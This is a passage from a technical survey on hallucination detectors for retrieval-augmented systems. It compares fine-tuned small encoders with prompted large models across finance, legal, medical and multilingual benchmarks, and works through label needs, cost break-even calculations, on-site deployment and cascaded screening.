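| Training examples from the domain | 4,000 | 38,000 | 1,500 |

Luna does worse on finance than a single GPT-3.5 prompt when its training data has no financial examples, but it beats the ensemble by eight points once they are added. On legal text, Luna does as well when trained without contracts as it does when trained with them.

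The two domains require different kinds of checking. The financial questions come from FinQA and TAT-QA and require calculations with figures from tables. For example, a table might give revenue of $120 million for one year and $150 million for the next, and an answer might state that revenue rose by 25%. Because 25% doesn't appear in the source, the detector has to find the right two cells and relate them. Belyi and colleagues attribute the poor result to tables, which were absent from the second version's training data. The legal questions come from CUAD, a collection of contracts. Contracts are long and full of technical terms, but they are prose, and finding a notice period in one is much like finding a date in an encyclopedia article.

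The legal result is less certain than the financial one. Only about 30 of the 500 legal test answers contain a hallucination, so the 95% interval around either score is roughly ±0.10. The 1,500 legal training examples probably include only about 90 hallucinations, which may be too few to teach the detector much. But the detector trained without legal examples beat the GPT-3.5 ensemble by eight points, so its ability to detect hallucinations seems to carry over to contracts.

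GPT-4-turbo labeled both the training and test data by listing the source sentences that support each sentence of an answer. This method is awkward when an answer contains a number calculated from several table cells. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore be agreement with GPT-4-turbo's mistakes, and we can't tell how much because this test has no human labels.

### From invented errors to biomedical claims

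In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas report a much steeper drop. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa encoder on 21,000 HaluEval examples, and it reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977 on other HaluEval examples. On SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with research abstracts that support or contradict them, its F1 fell to 0.517 and its AUROC to 0.515.

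The F1 understates this failure. The detector's accuracy of 34.9% and F1 of 0.517 are exactly what a program would get by flagging every claim, since about 35% of the SciFact test claims are contradicted by their abstracts.

Chundru and Biswas attribute the drop to the technical vocabulary and cautious wording of scientific claims. However, the detector may not have learned much about comparing a text with its source. When they removed the source from the test inputs, F1 on HaluEval's questions fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Evidently, the detector could recognise most of ChatGPT's deliberately wrong answers without checking them against the source. It relied more on the source for summaries, where F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Moving to SciFact changed both the subject and the way the errors arose, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

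The researchers also trained three detectors on 484 SciFact claims. PubMedBERT is an encoder pre-trained on biomedical abstracts and articles.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | HaluEval | 34.9% | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa | SciFact | 60.4% | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | HaluEval, then SciFact | 47.2% | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | SciFact | 76.4% | 0.627 | 0.808 |

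Only PubMedBERT clearly learned the task. None of the DeBERTa versions matched the 65.1% accuracy that accepting every claim would give. Chundru and Biswas conclude that pre-training text matters more than fine-tuning data.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. DeBERTa also failed when trained on 2,100 HaluEval examples, so 484 claims may have been too few for it to learn from. In the SciHal competition, the order was reversed: SciBERT, also pre-trained on scientific papers, scored far below DeBERTa, although both encoders there had prior training on NLI. Pre-training on the domain can help a lot when labels are scarce, but it doesn't help reliably enough to justify choosing an encoder without testing it.

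PubMedBERT's AUROC of 0.81 is much higher than the HaluEval detector's, but Chundru and Biswas did not test a prompted model on the same claims. A general model might do better without any biomedical labels.

### Learning medicine and learning to detect errors

Training on medical text can teach a model about medicine without teaching it to compare an answer with a source. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared general language models with existing models fine-tuned for medicine, using all of them as prompted judges. The 10,000 questions came from PubMedQA, a set based on biomedical research papers, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the wrong answers. Each wrong answer had to be within 10% of the length of the correct one, which removes the length clue found in HaluEval.

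| F1 | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| *General models* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| *Medical models* | | |
| Llama3-Med42, 8 billion | 0.416 | 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-UltraMedical, 8 billion | 0.619 | 0.773 |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | 0.570 | 0.648 |
| OpenBioLLM, 8 billion | 0.484 | 0.424 |

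When given the source, the general models averaged 0.784 even without GPT-4o, and the medical models averaged 0.660. These averages overstate the difference, because two of the medical models did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama while the other two did very badly. OpenBioLLM did worse with the source than without it.

UltraMedical is the closest comparison because it is a medical version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It scored 10 points higher than the general Llama when neither model had the source, but 2 points lower when both did. Medical knowledge seems to help a model that has to judge from memory, but to add little when the evidence is in the prompt. A RAG system always has a source to give the detector, so the relevant scores are those with the source, in the second column.

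However, MedHallu also tests whether an answer addresses the question, not only whether a source supports it. In 76% of the examples, the wrong answer misinterprets the question. In one illustration, the question is whether high doses of vitamin C help patients with sepsis survive, and the answer explains that vitamin C is water-soluble. A source might well support that answer, even though it is irrelevant. Pandit and colleagues also mainly kept wrong answers that at least one of three general models had mistaken for correct without the source. This selection put the general models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain their lead. The study included no small encoders.

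Training on the detection task itself has a much clearer effect. In *CuraView* (2026), fine-tuning a medical detector on carefully selected examples raised its F1 on safety-critical errors from 0.554 to 0.831. On a wider set of errors, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.823. A prompted Qwen3-Plus caught 83.3% of those errors, but only 54.4% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of about 0.66.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) compares fine-tuned medical detectors of 4 to 27 billion parameters with general models, including GPT-5.6, and concludes that training on the task brings gains that greater size does not. Its tests cover images as well as text. GPT-5.6 averaged a macro F1 of 80.0%, but its scores varied widely across the five medical datasets, from 45.1% to 97.5%.

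Detectors trained on one set of medical questions may also fail on another. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used BioMistral's neurons to detect its hallucinations on four medical question sets. The detectors scored an average of 0.80 on the set they were trained on and 0.60 on the other three. Two of the sets are parts of PubMedQA, and detectors trained on either part scored about 0.75 on the other. This suggests that detectors transfer well between questions of a similar form, but that a shared subject is not enough. The pattern resembles Luna's, although these detectors work differently from an encoder that reads a source.

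### Financial filings and court decisions

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built *PHANTOM*, the largest public test for finance, from documents that companies and funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), each example starts with a passage of roughly 500 tokens, for which a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer. PHANTOM's developers then surrounded the passage with other text from real filings, producing sources of up to 30,000 tokens with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Human experts checked some of the original examples.

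Ji and colleagues found that models without special training struggled severely with the long filings, and that fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM was a promising remedy. Chen, Zhu and Wang report that fine-tuning substantially improved a 7-billion-parameter model.

Some of that improvement could come from the length of the answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang analysed 15,443 pairs and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. Flagging every answer of at least 28 words would therefore catch all the hallucinations and pass at least half of the faithful answers. That gives a balanced accuracy of at least 75% without checking any answer against the filing. As on HaluEval, such a clue favours fine-tuned models over prompted ones.

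Chen, Zhu and Wang also had a language model write nine kinds of financial error, such as a wrong period or an invented regulation. Their first prompted detector missed 5.3% of the errors in the easiest category and 46.8% in the hardest. A redesigned version was 95.6% accurate, but its prompt included the correct answer, which an operator checking a live system would not have.

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) provides a human-checked test of 755 answers about the annual reports of large US companies. Prompted judges, including one with 235 billion parameters, were among the best methods, which had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86. LettuceDetect, Vectara's classifier and a DeBERTa model trained on NLI scored lower, and none of them had been trained for these reports.

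A lack of training on financial data can't fully explain that result, because a much simpler method matched the judges. This method used embedding models of 0.4 and 0.6 billion parameters to measure how similar an answer was to each line of the source. Many answers in this test are short and come from one part of the page, which suits a similarity measure. The 235-billion-parameter judge also had an advantage, since the same model had written the questions and answers.

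In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong tested small detectors on credit policies and sustainability reports from the banking industry, which are closer to the documents a company would have. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa outperformed the open-source alternatives. This supports fine-tuning for the task, but it doesn't show how a frontier model would do on the same documents.

Luna's good score on contracts is weak evidence that it would catch errors in other legal tasks. A legal assistant may, for example, attribute a standard to the wrong case or overstate what a statute permits. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such claims, based on recent decisions by appeal courts.

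The variety of legal language is a sound reason to use a generator for extracting relations, but not for a detector like Luna, which only chooses between "supported" and "unsupported" and never has to name a relation. *HalluGraph* (2025) compares graphs of the entities and relations in a source and an answer, and uses a model such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama to extract them. The paper argues that BERT-type encoders are good at choosing from fixed categories, while legal relations such as "contingent upon" and "indemnifies against" are too varied to list in advance.

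### A new language as a new domain

Most labelled examples are in English, so training data is similarly scarce for detectors in other languages. In *Turk-LettuceDetect*, Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) translated RAGTruth into Turkish with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They put tags around the hallucinated phrases so that the model could keep them marked in the translation. A full translation into one language took about 12 hours on a single GPU, and training each encoder took another two.

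The best of the three encoders, a ModernBERT adapted to Turkish, had a macro F1 of 0.727 for labelling tokens. A multilingual encoder reached 0.716, so pre-training specifically on Turkish made little difference. The Turkish ModernBERT did worse on summaries, with a macro F1 of 0.601 and an average recall over the two labels of 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Taş and colleagues also tested prompted models on whole answers. GPT-4.1 and Mistral caught up to 99% of the hallucinated answers but raised many false alarms. Qwen3-14B had the best balance, with an F1 of 0.743. On question answering, the highest AUROC for a prompted model was 0.727, against 0.883 for the Turkish ModernBERT. The encoder was trained on thousands of translated RAGTruth examples, the same advantage LettuceDetect has in English. Both the training and the test answers were translations, so a detector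 that does well on them may do worse on answers a model wrote in Turkish.

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) generated new errors in each language instead. They took Wikipedia articles with questions and correct answers, and used GPT-5-mini to rewrite the answers with wrong facts, dates or numbers. Each language had 4,000 training questions, each with a correct and an altered answer. The table gives the F1 for finding unsupported tokens.

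| Encoder | Parameters | Danish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin | 17 million | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| mmBERT-small | 140 million | 0.869 | 0.863 |
| EuroBERT | 210 million | 0.821 | 0.476 |

mmBERT did equally well in both languages, although German is much more common in training data. EuroBERT's low score in German is probably a failed training run, since the same encoder did well in Danish.

Every correct answer in the test appears word for word in its article, so a detector can do well by checking whether the answer is a copy. A detector that learned this shortcut would flag correct paraphrases, which are common in real answers. When Thoresen and Smart applied their detectors to answers from five language models, the detectors flagged up to 60% of the answers in Icelandic, compared with at most 7% in English. The researchers warn that false alarms may inflate the figures for languages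 with less data. Human labels for a few hundred Icelandic answers would show how large this effect is in Icelandic.

In a real application, the subject and the language can both differ from those in a detector's training data. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tests detectors on Korean conversations about finance, where a model may also lose track of what an earlier turn referred to. PHANTOM uses single English questions, so it doesn't test detectors on other languages or on references to earlier turns.

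### How many labels are enough?

Chundru and Biswas measured how performance grows with the number of examples by training DeBERTa on parts of HaluEval.

| Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.01 |
| 5,300 | 0.70 |
| 10,500 | 0.82 |
| 21,000 | 0.95 |

The paper concludes that about 5,000 labelled examples are enough for a usable detector, since a quarter of the data gives an F1 of 0.70, or 77% of the full performance. (That percentage is relative to the F1 of 0.915 in the main experiment; relative to the 0.95 in this series, it would be 74%.) But half of the HaluEval examples are hallucinated, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. The detector may therefore have learned very little at 0.70, and we can't tell without the AUROC at that point. The 5,000 figure also can't be applied directly to another domain, because HaluEval's errors are unusually easy to recognise.

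Other detectors give a rough range. The number of hallucinated examples is listed separately because a detector can't learn what errors look like from correct answers alone. Some counts are estimates based on the share of hallucinations in each dataset.

| Detector and domain | Training examples | Hallucinated | Labels from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, biomedical claims | 484 | 170 | People | AUROC 0.81 |
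| Luna, legal | 1,500 | 90 | GPT-4-turbo | No gain from legal examples |
| Luna, customer support | 4,000 | 880 | GPT-4-turbo | AUROC up by 0.02 |
| mmBERT, Danish | 8,000 | 4,000 | GPT-5-mini's edits | F1 0.87 on similar edits |
| LettuceDetect, RAGTruth | 15,000 | Over 6,000 | People | F1 0.79 |
| Luna, finance | 38,000 | 1,900 | GPT-4-turbo | AUROC up by 0.18 |

A few thousand domain examples have often been enough when the model could already compare two texts, as with the SciHal teams' NLI encoders and the probes of Volodichev and colleagues. PubMedBERT succeeded with a few hundred, but that is unusual. Luna's legal and customer-support scores suggest that a developer whose documents are ordinary prose may need no domain examples for training. There is more reason to collect them when the documents contain tables or require calculations.

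Synthetic examples can supply much of the training data if they come from the right documents. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) used automatically generated data to train a 4-billion-parameter detector that reached a macro F1 of 84.5% on the financial questions in HaluBench. Many of HaluBench's errors are synthetic too, which makes the result less impressive. The detector in *Team Cantharellus at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Mo, Vorontsov and Zang, 2025) also learned from synthetic data, but its predictions agreed fairly well with phrases that people had marked, in a competition the team entered in 13 languages.

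*Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that fine-tuning works best when the training answers have about the same style and hallucination rate as those in the live system. Training on sets in which nearly every answer was hallucinated made the detector flag answers too often. A developer can partly correct this by raising the threshold for flagging, but that won't correct a difference in style.

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a procedure for building training data in which people check only the answers that an existing detector flags. Supported answers that the detector wrongly flagged become difficult examples for the next round of training. If the detector accepts an answer and a strong language model agrees, the answer gets the label "supported" automatically. If the language model disagrees, the developers discard the answer. This saves a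 great deal of labelling, but an error that both models miss enters the training set unchecked and labelled as correct. Checking a random sample of the accepted answers would show how often that happens.

A small set of human test labels isn't enough to tell good detectors apart. PubMedBERT's AUROC of 0.81 was measured on 106 claims, 37 of them hallucinated, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±0.09. With 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated, the interval would shrink to about ±0.04. A company with ordinary documents might therefore need more human labels to choose a detector than to train one.

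## What do cost, privacy and rare errors mean for use in one domain?

A bank, a hospital or a research group usually needs a detector only for its own documents. Accuracy on those documents then matters more than an average over ten public datasets, and cost, delay and confidentiality become more important. The argument for training a specialised detector has four premises, each of which could be false.

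- The errors are of a recurring kind, so a model can learn from past ones. This is false if every new product, form or answering model brings new kinds of error.
- The organisation can get labelled examples. This is false if errors are very rare. If 1.7% of texts contain one, as in a set of peer reviews described below, someone has to read about 11,600 texts to collect 200 examples. At four minutes each, that takes roughly 770 hours.
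- The volume is high, or the verdict has to come quickly. This is false for a legal team that checks 50 memos a day and can wait a minute for each.
- The data may not leave the premises. This is false if a contract with a cloud provider satisfies the organisation's rules.

Training a small classifier is possible when errors recur and labels are available. High volume, a short deadline or confidential data can each be reason enough to train one. The case for training also depends on no ready-made detector being good enough. Existing small detectors often lose accuracy outside the domain they were trained on, but a large general model may need no further training, and some organisations can run one on their own machines.

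### What one check costs

Checking the 13,000 test claims in LLM-AggreFact with the 770-million-parameter version of *MiniCheck* cost $0.24 in 2024, for 18 minutes on a GPU at $0.80 an hour. The same checks cost $4.75 with GPT-3.5, $107 with GPT-4 and $165 with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the small model but cost about 450 times as much.

Nobody has published the cost of the same test with current models, but it can be roughly estimated by scaling the $165 by price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude 3 Opus at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and the current models in the table have the same five-to-one price ratio. The current prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI. The last column shows how many checks it takes for a specialised detector with an assumed outlay of $4,000 to become cheaper than the general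 model.

| Prompted model | Price per million tokens, read / written | 13,000 checks | Multiple of MiniCheck's cost | Checks to recover $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | $15 / $75 | $165 | 690 | 320,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $110 | 460 | 470,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $88 | 370 | 590,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $22 | 92 | 2.4 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.10 | 4.6 | 60 million |

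The estimates assume that every model reads and writes as many tokens as Claude 3 Opus did, and that MiniCheck still costs $0.24. A model that reasons before giving its verdict writes more tokens, so it costs more. The most capable models are hundreds of times as expensive as MiniCheck, as they were in 2024. The cheapest is less than five times as expensive, but it may not be good enough. In the test by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-luna wrongly flagged 70% of the supported answers.

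Decision models, which return a probability without writing text, weaken the cost argument for small classifiers more. Liu and colleagues paid $0.09 to check 2,675 RAGTruth answers with Perplexity's pplx, which had the same balanced accuracy as gpt-6-sol. At that rate, 13,000 checks would cost $0.44, about twice what MiniCheck cost on its own test.

### How many checks pay for the training?

The break-even point in the table is

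N = F / (L − s),

where F is the fixed cost of labelling and training, L is what the large model charges per check, and s is the running cost of the small model per check. At the 2024 prices, GPT-4 cost $0.00823 per check and MiniCheck $0.00002. The saving is $0.00821, and $4,000 divided by that is about 490,000 checks. If GPT-4 had been ten times cheaper, the break-even point would have been about 5 million. A company that makes 1,000 checks a day would reach 490,000 in 16 months and 5 million in almost 14 years. One check covers one claim, so an answer with eight sentences needs eight.

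The $4,000 would pay for labelling 1,000 examples at four minutes each and $50 an hour, with about $700 left for computing. It leaves out the salary of the engineer who builds and maintains the system, which could easily exceed $4,000. But F should include only the labels used for training, because the company needs a labelled test set whichever detector it chooses.

Prices can also change faster than a company can recover what it spent on its own detector. In June, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, OpenAI cut both prices by about 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis among the uses that can now become economical. GPT-6 Luna then cost half the reduced price. A team that compared its detector with GPT-5.6 Luna in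 June would have expected to break even after 4 to 5 million checks, but would need 60 million against GPT-6 Luna.

Discounts widen the range further. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, several models cost 30% less if the customer can wait up to two hours and 40% less for up to eight hours. These delays suit a nightly audit but not a live chatbot. Providers also charge less for rereading text they have stored. For Claude Fable 5.2, the reduced price is $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Checking twelve claims one at a time against a 2,000-token source means reading the source twelve times, which costs $0.19 at the full price and about $0.02 with storage.

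Retraining raises the break-even point. Suppose the domain changes after every M checks, because of a new contract template or a new answering model, and each update costs R. Spreading that cost over the checks in between gives

N = F / (L − s − R/M).

With a $1,000 update once a year and 1,000 checks a day, updates cost $0.0027 per check (R/M). Against GPT-4 in 2024, this raises the break-even point from 490,000 to about 730,000 checks. Against GPT-6 Sol, the small model saves only $0.0017 per check, which is less than the update cost, so it never pays for itself. A prompted judge also needs maintenance, because the best prompt differs between models and each new version has to be tested, but the company doesn't have to label new training data.

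All these figures include the cost of the GPU only while it is working. A live service may have to keep one running all day, which costs $19.20 at $0.80 an hour. At 1,000 checks a day, that is about two cents per check, more than twice the price of a check with GPT-4 in 2024. Running the GPU alone costs less than using Claude Fable 5.2 only above roughly 2,800 checks a day, and less than using GPT-6 Sol only above 11,000. A company with less traffic needs a detector that can share a machine with other work or run without a GPU.

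### Detectors on an ordinary laptop

Faujdar and Kadvani tested several public models without a GPU, on an Apple M4 laptop, using 2,000 HaluEval examples for each of three tasks. The strongest single model for reasoning was a DeBERTa encoder with 184 million parameters, trained on natural language inference (NLI) and fact checking. It processed 3.9 examples a second, or about 340,000 a day. The table gives AUROC.

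| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the source (ROUGE-L) | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| NLI encoder | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| NLI encoder and text similarity combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |
| NLI encoder, source split into chunks | Not tested | Not tested | 0.683 |

The encoder did poorly on summaries largely because it received too little of each document. Faujdar and Kadvani gave it the first 800 characters, but the median document has 3,458, so the evidence was often missing. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the AUROC to 0.629. At 3,200 characters it fell back to 0.577, because the input was longer than the encoder's configuration allows.

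Splitting the whole document into chunks and comparing every summary sentence with every chunk worked best, but it took about 20 times as many encoder runs. The laptop would need around five seconds per summary, so this version is practical for a nightly audit but too slow for most conversations. An encoder that accepts longer inputs, such as ModernBERT, might avoid much of that work.

The 0.873 on question answering is inflated by how HaluEval's wrong answers were written. ChatGPT wrote them to sound plausible, and they share more words with the source than the correct answers do. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore counted more overlap as a sign of hallucination, and with that rule simple word overlap beat the NLI encoder. The length of the wrong answers also helps identify them. The combined detector gives 60% of its weight to similarity on this task. In real answers, an invented detail often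 has no counterpart in the source, so the same rule could rate hallucinated answers as more reliable than correct ones. The encoder's 0.795 is a better guide to performance on real answers, but a company should expect to tune or train even that model on its own text.

A small local model no longer has a clear speed advantage over hosted models. It takes 0.25 seconds per check on a laptop, compared with two seconds per answer for gpt-6-sol in the test by Liu and colleagues. But hosted decision models took only about 0.3 seconds.

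### When the text has to stay on site

A confidentiality rule that only requires processing to stay in a certain region adds little to the cost. Anthropic charges 10% more for processing in the US, and OpenAI charges 10% more for its regional services. A rule against storage is harder to meet. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can get an exemption. A rule that text may not leave the building rules out every hosted model.

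*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a system for that last case, a research assistant that scientists in Leipzig run on their own hardware. It answers questions from a collection that can include unpublished manuscripts and internal reports. Fischer and colleagues run the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck on site to measure how well the sources support the answers. Sending questions and answers to a hosted judge would have defeated the purpose of the system.

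They tested MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses before relying on it, with an AUROC of 0.70 as the pass mark. It scored 0.950 on question answering, the task they needed it for, and 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. Testing a detector on the intended task first is good practice, but this test was small. If the responses were divided evenly, each score comes from about 40 responses, and the two lower scores could easily fall below the pass mark in a larger sample. The 0.950 may also be high by chance, since the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 0.881 on RAGTruth's questions in a larger test by Volodichev and colleagues. RAGTruth also contains no questions about the biophysics papers that the assistant searches.

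For each answer, the assistant gathers 26 to 38 passages on average, depending on the model, and may combine several of them in one claim. MiniCheck, the local judge, compares a claim with one passage at a time, so it misses support that comes only from several passages together. With the assistant's main model, it found support for an average of 54% of the claims in an answer. Fischer and colleagues call this a minimum and write that the remaining claims are typically combinations of passages. They support this with a test in which the assistant never invented a reference to a paper in its collection, but an answer can cite a real paper and still misreport it. The score is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, but if MiniCheck were used to flag individual claims, it would flag nearly half of them.

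A simpler fault, in the program that collected passages for MiniCheck, had a larger effect. In earlier runs, the program left out passages from two newer search tools. The judge's scores then showed no difference in support between the full assistant and a basic version that retrieves five documents. With all the passages included, the full assistant had almost twice the share of supported claims. Any detector, large or small, would have given misleading results without those passages.

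Confidentiality is a reason to run the detector locally, but a local detector doesn't have to be small. The Leipzig group also runs a general model with 27 billion parameters on two graphics cards, and could prompt it to judge whether answers are supported. The group still has a reason to use a separate model as the judge, because models tend to rate their own answers too highly. For a hospital with one spare processor, a small encoder may be the only detector that its rules and hardware allow.

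### Twenty errors in 1,161 reviews

Most test sets contain far more errors than a live system produces. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors at a realistic error rate, on human-written peer reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The detectors had to find statements about a paper that the paper doesn't support. For example, one reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5 when the paper set it at 0.2. Two experts read 1,161 reviews without a detector's help and found such errors in 20, or 1.7%.

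Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on reviews from another conference, ICLR, into which a language model had inserted errors. They compared these detectors with prompted models on the real reviews.

| Detector | Reviews with errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16 | 264 | 6% |
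| *Prompted* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14 | 388 | 3% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 is specialised but not small, with about 40 times as many parameters as the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck. The smaller fine-tuned model found fewer errors than Claude, the general model, and raised 88 times as many false alarms. Ready-made small detectors did even worse. On a set of whole reviews, half of which contained inserted errors, HHEM-2.1-Open had an accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing.

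The large fine-tuned model's low precision comes mainly from how rare the errors are. If a share π of texts contains an error, and a detector has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the correct texts, its precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, the same detector had a recall of 85%, a false-alarm rate of about 13% and a precision of 87%. Half of those reviews contained an error. At an error rate of π = 0.017, with r and f unchanged, the formula gives a precision of about 10%. The detector also had a higher false-alarm rate on the real reviews, 22%, which lowered the precision to 7%. For half the alarms to be correct at this error rate, even a detector that finds every error could wrongly flag at most 1.8% of the correct reviews.

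The experts may have missed some errors, so a few of the 252 apparent false alarms may have been correct. A separate check suggests that most were false. Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, and experts confirmed 11 of the 200 flagged cases they examined. Some of the false alarms arose because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper.

The choice between Claude and the fine-tuned Qwen3 depends on how serious a missed error is. Someone who checks the reviews Claude flags reads 20 reviews and misses three errors. With the Qwen3 detector, the same person reads 272 reviews and misses none. That is 84 extra reviews for each additional error found, which takes 14 hours if checking a review takes ten minutes. This is too much work to catch a misquoted threshold, but perhaps not to catch a wrong drug dose in another domain. A difference of three reviews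 is too small to show that the Qwen3 detector has the higher recall, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance.

The experiment gives some support to the premise that errors recur, since a detector trained on artificial errors from one conference found all the real errors at another. But the prompted Qwen3 had already found 19 of them, so the main benefit of training was a quarter fewer false alarms.

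### A cheap screen before a strong judge

Lin and colleagues suggest using their detector as a screen and passing the flagged reviews to a person or a stronger model, but they report no results for the second step. The expected results are easy to work out. Let r₁, f₁ and c₁ be the screen's recall, false-alarm rate and cost per text. Let c₂ be the judge's cost per text, and r₂ its recall on the texts with errors that the screen flags. The judge then receives a share q of all texts:

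q = πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁.

The whole system's recall is R = r₁ × r₂, and its cost per text is C = c₁ + q × c₂. The screen saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − q) × c₂, the average amount saved per text by sending fewer texts to the judge.

Suppose a company checks a million claims and 5% are unsupported. With a low threshold, its screen catches 95% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 30% of the supported ones. The judge catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. These rates are invented, but the costs are those given above for MiniCheck and Claude Fable 5.2. The last column assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes.

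| | Screen alone | Judge alone | Screen, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims found, of 50,000 | 47,500 | 45,000 | 42,750 |
| False alarms | 285,000 | 47,500 | 14,250 |
| Precision | 14% | 49% | 75% |
| Cost | $18 | $6,800 | $2,300 |

The combination costs a third as much as the judge alone and raises fewer false alarms, because both models have to flag a claim, but it misses 2,250 more unsupported claims. Real models often fail on the same cases, and if the screen also flags every supported claim that the judge wrongly flags, it removes none of the judge's false alarms. Recall in this example stays between 85% and 90% however the mistakes overlap.

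A screen needs high recall because the judge never sees the hallucinated answers that the screen misses. On RAGTruth's corrected labels, LettuceDetect caught 54.5% of the hallucinated answers at its usual threshold, so a system that used it as a screen would miss almost half of them even with a perfect judge. A detector used as a screen therefore needs a lower threshold than one that works alone.

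In the published counts, the screen flagged 272 of the 1,161 peer reviews, including all 20 with errors. If Claude then read only the flagged reviews and gave the same verdicts as before, it would again find 17 of the 20, with at most three false alarms. Claude would have 77% fewer reviews to read but would still miss three with errors. To find all 20, people would have to read the 272 flagged reviews themselves.

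The saving would also be small. Reading a 15,000-token paper costs $0.12 at Claude Fable 5.2's price, so skipping 889 papers saves the conference $107, minus the cost of running a 32-billion-parameter screen on all 1,161. Screening first makes more sense when there are millions of checks and the screen is very cheap. Another version, which Liu and colleagues tested successfully with pplx and jev, sends the second model only the cases where the first is unsure.

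An operator who uses a screen also has to keep labelling some of the texts it passes, to measure what it misses. When errors are rare, this takes many labels. The experts read 1,161 reviews to find 20 errors, and even a screen that caught all 20 could have a true recall of only about 84%.
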